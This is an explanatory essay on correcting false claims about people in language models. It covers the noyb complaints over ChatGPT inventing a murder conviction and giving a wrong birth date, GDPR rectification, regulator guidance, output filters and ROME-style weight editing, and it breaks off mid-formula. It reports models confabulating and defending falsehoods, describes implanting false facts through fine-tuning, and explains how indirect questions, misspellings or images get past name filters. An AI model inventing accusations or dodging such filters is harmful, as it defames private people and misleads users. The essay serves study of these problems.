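# Can a Specific False Belief Be Reliably Removed from a Trained Language Model?

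## How a language model comes to state a falsehood about a person

A large language model is a computer program that generates text, and products such as OpenAI's ChatGPT let people chat with one. These programs sometimes state falsehoods about real people. Article 16 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European data protection law that Norway also applies, gives people the right to have inaccurate data about them corrected, which lawyers call rectification. In an ordinary database, a clerk can find the wrong entry and overwrite it. Researchers have only partly answered the technical question of whether anyone can reliably do the same for one specific claim in a trained language model.

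On 20 March 2025 noyb (2025), a privacy organisation in Vienna, complained to the Norwegian data protection authority on behalf of a man who had asked ChatGPT who he was. The answer described him as a father who had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, tried to murder a third, and been sentenced to 21 years. The two boys had supposedly died in a pond near the family home in December 2020. None of this happened, and nobody has ever accused the man, who is not a public figure, of a crime. But he does have three sons, the answer had his home town right, and the age gap between the two boys it described was close to a real gap between his children.

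He wrote to OpenAI and got a template reply. noyb then asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and adjust the model to produce accurate results about him. noyb reports that Ireland's authority has since taken the lead on the case. By the time of the complaint, ChatGPT had begun to search the web for people users asked about, and according to noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025), the murder story had stopped appearing. OpenAI pointed to the same change in a statement to Euronews (2025). noyb answered that the incorrect data might still be in the model. Both may be right, since OpenAI was talking about the product and noyb about the network within it.

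### From text to probabilities

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It converts each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a small neural network then transforms each list. The numbers produced along the way are called activations, and they differ with every prompt. The model computes them using its weights, billions of numbers in a large model, which stay the same from one conversation to the next.

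The stack finally outputs a probability for every possible next token. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) gives the example of "New Orleans is in", after which a good model assigns a high probability to "Louisiana" and a low one to "banana". The program uses these probabilities to pick a token, appends it to the text and runs the whole computation again.

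The model never consults a record about the person in this loop. It writes a biography one token at a time, and each token narrows what can plausibly follow. The Norwegian answer first introduced the man as someone who "gained attention due to a tragic event". After those words, a tragic event had to come next, and many newspaper paragraphs about family killings show how such a text continues. This is a reconstruction that nobody outside OpenAI can check, but it fits an experiment from 2023. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) reports that ChatGPT and GPT-4 would state a wrong answer and then support it with further false claims. When questioned separately, ChatGPT identified 67% of its own mistakes and GPT-4 identified 87%.

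Training sets the model's weights. In the first phase, pretraining, developers give the model the beginning of a passage and adjust the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable. They repeat this over a large part of the web. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. For chat products, it usually includes a stage in which people rate alternative answers and developers adjust the weights to make higher-rated answers more likely.

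Fine-tuning can change every weight, which is expensive. Many researchers instead use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. They freeze a table of weights $W$, with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, and train only a small addition to it:

$$W' = W + BA$$

Here $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns, and $r$ is small. If $d$ and $k$ are both 4,096 and $r$ is 16, training adjusts about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The product $BA$ is the adapter. Engineers can merge it into $W$, or keep it in a separate file so they can remove it later. This is convenient, but it is a weakness if the adapter holds a correction, because removing the adapter also removes the correction. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used LoRA to implant false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, a model from Meta with 70 billion weights.

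The model is the trained network. The public uses a system that combines the model with standing instructions, a search function, filters and an interface.

### Three sources of a false statement

Training text contains many errors, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) notes that models reproduce some of them. If a newspaper once confused two people with the same name and its article went into the training set, the model may repeat the confusion. Correcting the article helps the next model if its developers collect the page again, but it doesn't change the weights of the present one. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) explains that no one can locate a single piece of training data in the weights and delete it. To remove the error, developers have to change the weights indirectly or train a new model without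 the article.

Other falsehoods appear in no training text, and the model generates them itself. Most people call this hallucination, though confabulation describes it better. Meyerdierks and Jansen, in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, define hallucinations as new content, as opposed to reproduced errors. Because the falsehood is new, developers have no bad document to remove. Deleting the training texts about the person could make the problem worse, because the model would have less true information to draw on. Developers instead have to change what the model does when it lacks information, either by supplying the right answer or by training it to give none.

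The falsehood may also come from outside the model. A system can run a web search, or fetch passages from a connected collection of documents, and place the text in the prompt before the model answers. *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026), by the French data protection authority CNIL, warns that a person can wrongly conclude from such an answer that the model holds data about them. The remedy is then to correct the web page or document, or to stop the system from fetching it, rather than to edit the model's weights.

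An operator can in principle tell these cases apart. If the false statement disappears when search is off and nothing is added to the prompt, it came from supplied text. If it persists, the operator can look for it in the training data, if that data still exists. The Norwegian complaint does not contain enough information for this test. The murder story looks like a confabulation, since there was no crime to report. The source of the true details is less clear. A web page may have mentioned the man's family, the system may have added something to the prompt, or the model may have correctly guessed a plausible town and number of children.

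Accurate web search results can also hide a false statement that the model would still generate without them, a possibility noyb raised.

### Why birth dates go wrong

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* gives the clearest account of confabulation, using birthdays as an example. Kalai, its first author, and his colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered "03-07" (3 July or 7 March), then 15 June, then 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. noyb's earlier complaint against OpenAI, from April 2024, was about a public figure's date of birth.

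A birth date is an arbitrary fact. Grammar has patterns that a model can learn from other sentences, but no quantity of other people's birthdays reveals this one. Kalai and colleagues turn this into a theorem by way of a simpler task, that of sorting statements into valid and erroneous ones. Take any pretrained model and use it as a sorter: call a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. Test the sorter on a mixture, half true statements and half random plausible errors. Then

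$$\text{err} \geq 2 \cdot \text{err}_{\text{sort}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

where err is the share of errors in what the model generates, $\text{err}_{\text{sort}}$ is the share of statements it sorts wrongly, and $|V|/|E|$ is the number of valid statements divided by the number of plausible errors. For birthdays that ratio is tiny, because each person has 364 wrong dates. The last term, $\delta$, measures how far the model's probabilities are out of line with the training text, and pretraining tends to make it small. On a date that never appeared in training the sorter can do little better than toss a coin. Its error rate is then near one half, and the model's own error rate is near one.

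A method that goes back to Alan Turing uses the facts that appear exactly once in a training set to estimate the share of facts missing from it. If many items appear only once in a sample, many others probably don't appear at all. Kalai and colleagues show that, for arbitrary facts, a pretrained model's error rate is at least the share of facts seen once, less some small corrections. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. With 100 million training examples, the corrections for sample size and for the number of possible dates together lower this minimum by about two percentage points. The theorem uses the dates seen once to estimate how much the model never saw, and the model may well reproduce those dates correctly. The result assumes training text with no errors in it, so cleaning up the data would not remove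 the problem.

The theorem does not make confabulation inevitable. It applies to pretrained models, and would not cover a model that answered "I don't know" to every doubtful question. Later training could teach a model to do this, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage it. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. Under that scoring, guessing a birthday, with one chance in 365 of being right, has a higher expected score than answering "I don't know". They propose that tests state a confidence level $t$ and deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer, which makes guessing worthwhile only when the model's confidence is above $t$.

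This theory explains wrong birthdays better than it explains the murder story. Everyone has a birthday, but so few people have killed their children that a model that had learned the base rate should have produced something more ordinary. The question probably led it to the murder story, because most texts that explain who an unknown private person is were written after something happened to that person. Both accounts do predict errors about private individuals with few or no mentions online, whereas models seldom make errors about Einstein.

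### What it means for a model to believe something

DeepSeek-V3 gave three dates in three attempts, so it would be strange to say that it believed any of them. The word "belief" is useful when a model gives the same wrong date every time, works out the wrong age from it and repeats it when the user objects. From here on, a model "believes" a claim to the extent that it tends to state the claim, reason from it and defend it across many contexts. This definition implies nothing about consciousness. Slocum and colleagues use a similar definition and also compare the model's activations for the claim with those for statements it treats as true.

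noyb reproduced a single answer from ChatGPT, which leaves open whether the model had a belief about the man or merely produced an unlucky run of tokens. The difference matters for any correction. A stable belief gives an engineer something definite to change, while a tendency to improvise may yield a different crime on the next attempt.

Daniel Dennett's work gives philosophical support for using the word this way. His essay *True Believers* contrasts two views of belief. On the first, whether someone has a belief is an internal matter of fact, like whether they have a virus. On the second, it is more like whether they have style, and the answer depends partly on what the person asking is interested in. Dennett's own proposal, the intentional stance, is close to the second view. We treat something as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want, and predict its actions from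 that. He did not regard these beliefs and wants as fictions, and in a passage quoted in Lancaster University's *The intentional stance*, he describes beliefs and intentions as patterns that hold "with great vigor" through all kinds of physical variation.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether language models show such patterns. They took 500 cases in each of three fields, one of them screening patients for kidney disease, and gave nine models 16 differently framed requests about each case. Some requests asked for a probability, some asked for a decision, and some offered a bet. The researchers then assigned each case one number, the supposed degree of belief, and used it to predict answers they had held back. For the most capable models, the predictions put cases in the right order 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The predictions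 were much less accurate for weaker models. The models were judging cases described in the prompt, so the result applies only by analogy to remembered facts about a person. In two models, about half the variation in stated probabilities for the same case depended on which line of reasoning the model had happened to write first, so some of what looks like the model's belief is specific to the individual conversation.

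Sceptics reject the word "belief" altogether. *AI and World Models* (2026) holds that language models have no beliefs, and that people habitually see minds in anything that converses. According to an older argument, a model merely predicts sequences and so cannot know anything. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what a system was optimised for with how it succeeds. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet they track the truth in some domains.

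They do not consider the matter settled in the models' favour, though. Because a model's behaviour gives limited evidence and its internals can be inspected, they look for a representation of truth in the activations. To count as belief-like, it should be accurate on questions the model ought to get right, coherent enough not to treat both a claim and its negation as true, uniform across subjects, and used by the model in producing its output. These standards are hard to meet. In earlier work, the two tested a probe, a simple classifier that uses the activations to predict whether a sentence is true. It scored over 80% on common facts, but between 40 and 60% when the test included sentences containing "not".

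The more awkward doubt for rectification is whether a language model has a single set of beliefs to correct. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) ask in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* whether a model is like an agent with one set of beliefs, a database, or a simulator of the many people who wrote its training text. If it is a simulator, a correction may reach one simulated speaker and miss the others. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adds that a change of context easily alters what a model appears to believe, and that models readily start playing a role when given a description of a situation. "Across many contexts" is therefore the demanding part of the definition, and asking one question in one setting cannot establish that a belief is gone.

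### Four grades of removal

Bogen and colleagues distinguish between removing the influence of data from a model's weights and suppressing content in its outputs, two aims that people often confuse. Rectification requires finer distinctions, because the person wants the model to state the truth as well as stop stating the falsehood, and because a false claim can do damage without appearing in the answer.

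1. The system no longer states the falsehood. A filter, a refusal or a web search can bring this about while the weights stay as they were.
2. The system states the truth instead. For a birthday this means the correct date. For the man in Norway it would mean that a question about his criminal record gets the answer that he has none.
3. The falsehood no longer affects reasoning. Suppose a user asks whether the man would make a good coach for a children's football team. The answer might never mention murder and still advise against him.
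4. Nobody can recover the falsehood from the weights, whether by ingenious prompts, by further training or by reading the activations.

Meeting a higher grade does not guarantee meeting the lower ones. Retraining a model without an offending article removes everything that article contributed, but the new model can still generate the same claim from other material or confabulate a new one. The fourth grade also fits a confabulation poorly, because the weights never stored the story as such, and only a tendency to produce it could be recovered. According to noyb, adding web search brought ChatGPT to the first grade for the man in Norway.

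## What the law demands, and the output filters offered in answer

Lawyers disagree about whether the man in Norway's right to rectification requires OpenAI to change the model's weights or only to stop its product from calling him a murderer. Meanwhile, companies have mostly responded by filtering their products' output.

### What the GDPR requires

The GDPR protects personal data, which it defines as any information relating to an identified or identifiable human being. Its duties fall on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. OpenAI is the controller for the consumer version of ChatGPT.

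Article 5(1)(d) requires controllers to keep personal data accurate and, where necessary, up to date. They must take "every reasonable step" to erase or rectify inaccurate data without delay, taking into account the purpose for which they use it. This duty applies even if nobody complains. The words "reasonable" and "purpose" leave room for argument, and the UK's data protection authority, the ICO, relied on purpose in provisional guidance of April 2024. The ICO would require little accuracy of a tool for creative writing and much more of one that could harm people if it got facts wrong, according to Théodore Christakis, a law professor who described the guidance in late 2024 for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. People use ChatGPT both for creative writing and for tasks where factual errors could cause harm.

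Article 16 of the GDPR gives individuals the right to have inaccurate data about them rectified without undue delay. They can also have incomplete data completed, for instance by adding a statement of their own. Article 17 gives them a right to erasure only on certain grounds, such as when the controller no longer needs the data or never had a lawful reason to use it. That right does not apply where the data must be kept for freedom of expression and information. Article 16 has no comparable list of grounds and exceptions, so in principle inaccuracy alone is enough.

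The two rights can lead to different results. If a hospital has recorded the wrong blood group, rectification puts the right one in the file, while erasure leaves the field empty. For an invented murder conviction in a database, both have the same result, because deleting it leaves a clean record, which is the truth. But a language model asked about the man's criminal record will still generate an answer, and removing the old story does not ensure that the new answer is true. He also would not want ChatGPT to volunteer that he has never killed anyone, since he told noyb that some people think there is no smoke without fire.

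Article 12(3) gives a controller one month to tell the person what it has done about a request. It can take two more months if requests are complex or numerous, but must explain the delay within the first month. Article 19 requires it to report a rectification or erasure to everyone it disclosed the data to, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. For example, a bank that corrects a false record of a missed payment must tell the credit agency it sent the record to. A company that has handed out copies of a model has a harder job, since every copy contains the same weights.

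Article 11 covers controllers that cannot tell whose data they hold. They do not have to collect extra information just to answer requests. If they can show that they cannot identify the person, the rights of access, rectification and erasure do not apply unless the person supplies information that makes identification possible.

OpenAI described its difficulty with identification in an earlier case, which the Irish authority closed in May 2025. According to the Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025), someone asked OpenAI in June 2023 for a copy of all the personal data used to train its models, then complained to the Dutch authority. OpenAI replied in autumn 2024 that it does not link its training data to identities and has no index by person. It could search for a specific identifier, such as an email address, but had not found this person's. It promised to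 filter their verified personal data out of future training runs. The complainant was still dissatisfied in October 2024 but did not reply when the authority later asked whether to pursue the complaint, and the authority treated it as resolved.

That promise leaves existing models as they are, and it would do little against a confabulation.

### Whether there is personal data to correct

Before addressing how to correct anything, a company can deny that a confabulated statement is personal data or that the model contains any personal data.

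The first objection has some force when nobody would take the statement as information. If a user asks for a story in which a neighbour is a pirate, the story makes a false statement about a real person, but it would be odd to demand its rectification. Meyerdierks and Jansen, who raised this question in October 2026, think the answer depends on whether a statement appears fictional or factual. The answer in the Norwegian case looks like personal data by that test, because it used the man's full name, included real details of his family, and responded to a plain question about who he was.

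It also doesn't help OpenAI much that the story was invented. A right to rectify inaccurate personal data presupposes that false information can be personal data. The EU's Court of Justice has also counted an examiner's comments on a candidate's answers as the candidate's personal data, even though they are opinions. The CNIL, France's data protection authority, says that a person whom a model wrongly accuses of crimes or presents as dead has a reason to object.

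The second objection matters more for engineering. If a model contains no personal data, nobody can demand a change to its weights, and a filter that stops the false output may be all the law requires. Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI) took this view in its July 2024 discussion paper, *Large Language Models and Personal Data*. Denmark's authority had reached a similar conclusion in 2023.

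The Hamburg authority's argument begins with tokens. A typical tokenizer splits the name "Mia Müller" into "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and the model uses the same fragments in other words. Training adjusts the weights so that "ller" is more likely to follow "Mü" in some contexts and "he" in others, as in "Mühe", the German word for effort. The authority argues that none of this is information about a woman called Mia Müller. It contrasts the fragments with the data in earlier court cases, such as internet addresses and vehicle identification numbers, which each point to a particular device or vehicle and through it to a person, even though they may look like meaningless strings.

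The authority accepts that researchers have extracted training text, including information about people, from some models. But the Court of Justice counts only means of identification that are lawful and do not take disproportionate effort. Extraction attacks require expertise, and checking whether the output is memorised or made up requires the original training data. The authority doubts that such an attack shows that the model stores personal data in the legal sense.

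Critics answer that an attack is often unnecessary, since anyone can ask a chatbot for Donald Trump's date of birth and get the right answer. Christakis sums up their position as "If it comes out, it must be in there". The argument from fragments would also imply that a file of medical records contains no personal data, because a text file stores names as character codes that occur in every other file too. A file or model contains personal data if someone can recover the information from the arrangement of the pieces. Hamburg's best reply is that no key restores the whole training text from a model, as a key restores an encrypted file. But a single recoverable date of birth is already personal data, even if the rest of the text cannot be recovered.

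Nolte, Finck and Meding (2025), in *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models*, argue for treating models themselves as personal data. Developers train on web pages full of personal information, and models with more capacity memorise more of it. Nolte and colleagues also point out that researchers can alter specific facts in a model. Hamburg's authority had asserted that nobody can adjust particular weights without risking the functioning of the whole model. It cited an experiment in which Anthropic changed a single feature of its model Claude, after which the chatbot brought every conversation round to the Golden Gate Bridge. The authority's claim is about engineering, so experiments on knowledge editing can test it.

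The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, took a middle course in December 2024. Ireland's authority had asked for its view, noting that the authorities had no common position. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) rejects a general rule and leaves authorities to decide case by case. A model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if two likelihoods are "insignificant": that someone could extract data about people in the training set directly from the model, and that someone could obtain such data through queries, on purpose or by accident. Authorities must consider all the means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

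A chatbot that tells users about politicians will have trouble passing this test, and the CNIL says that large language models generally don't count as anonymous. Hamburg's authority may no longer hold its old view. Pesch (2025) cites two independent, unnamed sources who say the authority explicitly abandoned that view at a court hearing in Cologne on Meta's AI training.

However, confabulations fit the Board's test badly. The test concerns data on people whose information the developers used in training. If a model can recite a prime minister's birthday, it contains personal data about the prime minister. But that doesn't mean the same model contains a murder story about a private citizen in Norway, which it may have put together for the first time when he typed in his name. So the prevailing view among regulators supports noyb more clearly on reproduced errors than on invented ones.

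All sides accept that a system's answer about a named person can be personal data. Even Hamburg's paper allows people to claim rectification of a system's inputs and outputs. The sides still disagree about whether a company that has stopped the false answer has to do anything else.

### The birth-date complaint

noyb first put that question to a regulator in 2024. The complaint did not name the public figure who had asked for his date of birth, but Max Schrems, noyb's founder, confirmed to Fortune (2024) that it was him. ChatGPT repeatedly gave a wrong date when asked. He requested access to the data OpenAI held about him and asked the company to rectify or erase the date.

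OpenAI replied that it could not correct the error. According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024), the company said it could block data on certain prompts, such as those with the man's name, but only by filtering all information about him. Christakis quotes the rest of the argument from the complaint, which is that blocking everything would violate OpenAI's freedom to inform and the public's right to be informed, because the man is a public figure.

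OpenAI argued against applying its filter because the filter was too blunt. That is a fair objection to erasing a public figure from the product, and Article 17 allows for it, but it is a poor answer to a request for rectification, because correcting the error would leave the public better informed.

noyb filed its complaint with the Austrian authority on 29 April 2024. It asked the authority to investigate how OpenAI keeps personal data accurate, to order the company to answer the access request and comply with the GDPR, and to impose a fine. Maartje de Graaf, a lawyer at noyb, argued that a system which cannot produce accurate results must not generate data about individuals at all. In its Norwegian complaint noyb added that the law covers data a company keeps internally as well as data it shows to others, and that a notice telling users to check important information does not discharge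 the duty of accuracy.

In May 2024, the Board's task force on ChatGPT supported noyb on one point, stating that a "technical impossibility cannot be invoked to justify non-compliance" (quoted in Bloomberg Tax's *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach*). Christakis takes the other side, arguing that a duty to remove every inaccuracy from the model would require constant attempts to extract personal data, or continuous retraining, with great expense and environmental damage. He says a wrong guess at a celebrity's birthday, for example, harms nobody and should not lead to a fine. He may be right about birthdays, but judging errors by their harm is also a reason to take the Norwegian case more seriously.

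Neither complaint has produced a decision. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", the authority in the country where a company has its main European establishment leads on cross-border cases, and OpenAI set up an Irish company in February 2024. According to the log in noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, the Austrian authority tried conciliation in May and said that it would otherwise send the complaint to Ireland. In June OpenAI answered the access request, incompletely according to noyb. In September the Austrian authority found that it was not solely responsible for the case, and in January 2025 the Irish authority passed it to a complaint-handling unit. The case list in noyb's *Artificial Intelligence* still showed the complaint as pending in autumn 2026, almost two and a half years after filing.

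The Norwegian complaint also went to Ireland's authority, which sent an update as lead authority in June 2025. noyb still listed the case as pending in late November 2026. The Cross-Border Data Forum, a research group on data law, suggests that the move to Ireland may have absorbed or frozen the other European investigations into ChatGPT's launch.

### What the French authority would accept

While those cases are pending, the CNIL has issued guidance on what it expects of companies. The version of 5 January 2026 deals with models and training data separately and ranks the available remedies, though it is not a ruling in any case.

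A person can exercise rights over the training data and, unless the model is anonymous, over the model itself. The CNIL concedes that a company usually cannot find everything its model has memorised about one person, so Article 11 applies and the person may have to help, for example by sending the prompts that produce the false statement. The company should then run its own prompts. If it still cannot tell whether the model has memorised something, it should say so.

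The CNIL considers retraining on a corrected dataset the most effective remedy because it changes the model itself. A company may handle several requests in one periodic retraining. If it cannot retrain within the one to three months that Article 12(3) allows, it can use filters in the meantime. After retraining, it must supply users with the new version, if necessary under contracts that forbid them to keep using the old one.

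If retraining would be disproportionate, whether temporarily or permanently, a company may use filters instead. But it must show that the filters are effective and robust, which the CNIL explains as meaning that nobody can circumvent them. Hardly any filter would meet that standard if it were taken literally.

The CNIL also prefers general rules to a blacklist of people who have complained. A general rule might be to detect personal data in any output and replace names with pseudonyms, wherever the product does not need to supply such data. This preference makes sense for confabulations, because a blacklist protects only people who have discovered that a chatbot is giving strangers false information about them. The man in Norway found out because he happened to ask. A rule against giving life stories of private individuals without a source would have protected him before he asked, and would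 also protect people who never ask.

General filtering rules help Schrems much less, because people legitimately want to know about public figures and hiding his name does not supply his date of birth. The CNIL's guidance lists filters as a response to requests for rectification, but a filter that only removes text can at best erase information rather than correct it.

Proportionality limits all of these duties. The CNIL weighs the sensitivity of the data and the harm it could do against the company's freedom to do business, which depends on how much computing, energy, money and staff the remedy would take. False accusations of crime weigh heavily in this balance. The CNIL gives two examples. In the first, a public figure asks a developer to erase them from a language model that correctly describes the offices public figures hold. The developer may in principle refuse, because retraining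 is very expensive. In the second, a model built for insurers reveals how much one person received in settlement of a claim, and the company must propose a solution. Neither example involves a false statement about a private person. In such a case, the factors point towards a duty to act, though not necessarily to retrain.

The legal duty also depends partly on what researchers can do. The CNIL warns that if methods for identifying people in models or for unlearning improve, companies will have to grant some requests they can refuse today.

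### How an output filter works, and how it fails

An output filter sits between the model and the user. In a simple version, the model generates an answer and a second program scans it for people's names (named entity recognition). The program looks up each name in a list of approved removal requests. If it finds a match, it cuts off the answer, deletes a passage or substitutes a refusal. Christakis describes a variant in which the system checks the list before it generates anything about the person.

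The engineer has to choose what the filter should look for. Matching a name takes little computation and is predictable, but it blocks true statements about the man along with the false one. Matching a claim requires a second model to judge whether a sentence accuses this man of murder, in any wording and any language. That model will sometimes miss the accusation or block a sentence that denies it. If the engineer makes it stricter, it will miss fewer accusations but wrongly block more sentences.

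In late November 2024, users found what seemed to be simple output filters in ChatGPT. It stopped with an error message whenever it was about to write the name "David Mayer". OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake, and ChatGPT could soon write it again. Several other names triggered the same error. One was Brian Hood, the name of an Australian mayor who ChatGPT had earlier said went to prison for bribery, when in fact he had reported the bribery. Another belonged to an American law professor about whom ChatGPT had invented an allegation of sexual harassment. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI had blocked these names after complaints.

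If so, Hood got the only option Schrems had been told was available, which stopped ChatGPT from libeling him but also from telling a voter in his town who the mayor was.

The block also stopped answers about everyone else with the same name. To avoid this, the program has to work out which person an answer is about. Context usually makes this clear for a public figure, but there may be little context for a private individual, and a confabulated answer can mix details of several people or describe nobody real. A short list of exact names is also easy to abuse, because anyone could have put a blocked name on a web page and made ChatGPT stop when it repeated the name.

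The episode also illustrates the CNIL's worry about blacklists. If a system gives no answer for some names, people can find out who is on the list by trying names. Users did this in 2024, and newspapers printed the results. The CNIL asks companies that use a blacklist to keep it secure and to assess whether gaps in the output reveal who has objected. A noticeable gap is an unsatisfactory outcome for someone who wants strangers to stop connecting them with a crime.

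Indirect questions can also get round a filter. A program that looks for a wrong date of birth will let through a wrong age, a wrong star sign, or the claim that the man was still at school in a year when he had already graduated. A program that looks for a name will let through an answer that calls him "the applicant" throughout. Engineers can make the program check the user's question too, but users can misspell a name, describe the person instead, or upload a CV as an image. Sometimes the output contains nothing a filter could detect, as when a chatbot advises against choosing the Norwegian father as a football coach but doesn't mention murder.

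Output filters also don't carry over to copies of the model, because they are part of the system around it. Anyone can download an open-weight model such as DeepSeek-V3 and run it without its developer's filters. The CNIL expects model providers to make sure that filters are in place even when others run the system, and to give those others the means to apply them. A provider can enforce this through contracts with business customers, but has no practical way to do so once strangers have copied the weights.

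Filters do stop the most common form of the harm, in which an employer or neighbour types a person's name into a popular chatbot and reads something false about them. A company can install one in an afternoon.

### What OpenAI offers now

OpenAI's help page *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT* describes a form people can now use if ChatGPT gives information about them that is inaccurate, excessive, irrelevant or no longer appropriate. They need no account, but must supply proof of identity, links to the chats containing the information, and detailed reasons. OpenAI then weighs the request against freedom of expression and the public interest, considering the person's role in public life, the sensitivity of the information and its effect on them. If it agrees, it prevents the information from appearing in ChatGPT's responses.

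The page does not explain how OpenAI prevents this. It describes such requests as erasure, the right to be forgotten or objection, and its form is for removing data, so the process is closer to Article 17 and the right to object than to Article 16.

The requirement to send links to chats works better for an error the model repeats than for a confabulation, which may change from one chat to the next. The harmful chats also belong to other people, so the person affected may be unable to link to them. OpenAI says that it cannot independently investigate disputed facts and relies on the evidence in the request. A birth certificate can prove a date of birth, but someone accused of a crime that never happened has to document that it didn't happen. An extract from the criminal register may be enough.

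OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy*, updated on 24 August 2026, lists rectification among users' statutory rights. Anyone who finds false information about themselves can ask OpenAI to correct or remove it. The company promises to consider the request in light of the law and "the technical capabilities of our models".

That last phrase continues the old dispute. OpenAI now accepts requests for correction but reserves the right to reply that correction is impossible, and the Board's task force said in 2024 that impossibility is no excuse. The help page also limits its promise to ChatGPT and does not mention products that other companies build on the same models.

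### A court order about outputs

In Germany, two publishing companies got a faster result, winning an injunction against Google within four months of their first complaint. The GDPR does not protect companies, so they relied on their right to their business reputation.

On 20 January 2026, according to the companies, someone searched for the publisher's name together with the German word for a scam. Google's AI Overview, a summary that a language model writes above the search results, described the publisher as known for dubious practices, luring customers into subscriptions and often changing its name. The summary linked to a warning on a law firm's website. The companies said it had confused them with unrelated firms.

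Their lawyer wrote to Google on 2 February. Google replied to the emailed copy that it could not process complaints sent to that address and referred them to an online form, which they filled in. They said a search on 10 February still brought up much the same text. On 24 February, Google asked for more information.

On 28 May, a regional court in Munich granted most of what the plaintiffs asked for (LG München I, 2026). It barred Google from repeating specific claims in its overviews, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. The court treated an overview as Google's own content, so the company is directly liable and cannot rely on the exemptions EU law gives hosts and search engines. *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026) also reports that the judges distinguished these summaries from ordinary search results. Vetrugno, in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm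 Speaks?*, considers the theory of liability new but the falsehood ordinary. Google disagreed with the ruling and planned to appeal, according to a statement in Xpert.Digital's *When AI commits character assassination* (2026).

The order concerns what Google's system displays and leaves the method to Google. Google could change which pages the system retrieves, filter the summaries, or show none for these searches. The court issued the injunction even though the summaries had already dropped the false claim before the judgment and instead correctly warned readers not to confuse the publisher with a dubious firm mentioned in similar contexts. OpenAI's addition of web search also stopped the murder story, but it gave the man in Norway no enforceable assurance that the story won't return.

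The Munich reasoning does not fully apply to his case. An older German ruling had spared search engines partly because they cannot investigate what strangers write on their own pages. According to the trade publication PPC Land, the Munich judges answered that Google can check a summary against its source pages without contacting anyone. OpenAI can make the same check when ChatGPT searches the web before answering, but not when the model writes from its weights alone, because there is no page to compare the answer with.

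## Editing one fact in the weights

When a chatbot writes about someone from its weights alone, a lasting correction has to change the weights. Hamburg's data protection authority doubted that anyone could do this safely, but researchers had been trying since at least 2021. Their approach, called knowledge editing, changes a model's answer about one fact without retraining the model from scratch.

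Most of these methods take a locate-then-edit approach, in which the engineer picks out the layers that seem to store a fact and computes a small change to their weights. The classic example is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). Newer methods have surpassed it, but many reuse its reasoning.

### Tracing a fact through the layers

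ROME represents a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, written $(s, r, o)$. In "The Space Needle is in Seattle", the subject is the Space Needle, the relation is "is in" and the object is Seattle. In Max Schrems's complaint, the subject is Schrems, the relation is "was born on" and the object is the wrong date. An edit keeps the subject and relation and replaces the object with a new one, $o^*$.

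Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to study where GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion weights, stores such facts. This procedure runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown".

1. In the clean run, the model completes the prompt normally, and the researchers record all its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the numbers that represent the subject's name. The model can no longer tell what the sentence is about, and "Seattle" becomes less likely.
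3. In the restoration run, they add the same noise but copy one activation back in from the clean run, at one layer and one token. The rest of the computation then proceeds as usual.

If "Seattle" becomes much more likely again in the third run, the restored activation must carry a lot of the information. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single activation, at layer 15 on the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, the small neural networks in the middle layers contributed much more than attention did. Meng and colleagues concluded that these networks add remembered properties of the subject at the end of its name, and that attention later copies the information to the place where the model produces the answer.

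### A layer as a memory

In the small network in each layer, a first table of weights, followed by a simple nonlinear function, turns the incoming activation into a long list of numbers. A second table, $W$, multiplies this list to produce another, which the layer adds to the activation. ROME treats $W$ as a memory. The input list is a key, which represents the subject, and the output list is a value, which carries what the model has learned about that subject.

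To edit a fact, the engineer first needs the subject's key, $k^*$. The activation at the end of a name depends partly on the words before it, so the engineer has the model generate 50 short random texts, puts the name after each one, and averages the resulting keys.

The engineer then finds a value, $v^*$, that makes the model give the new answer. An optimisation procedure substitutes a trial value for the layer's own output and adjusts it until the model completes the prompt with $o^*$, for example "Paris" instead of "Seattle". The procedure also penalises changes to the model's predictions after "Space Needle is a", so that the model still describes the Space Needle as a tower. The weights do not change during this search.

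Finally, the engineer adds a change $\Delta$ to $W$:

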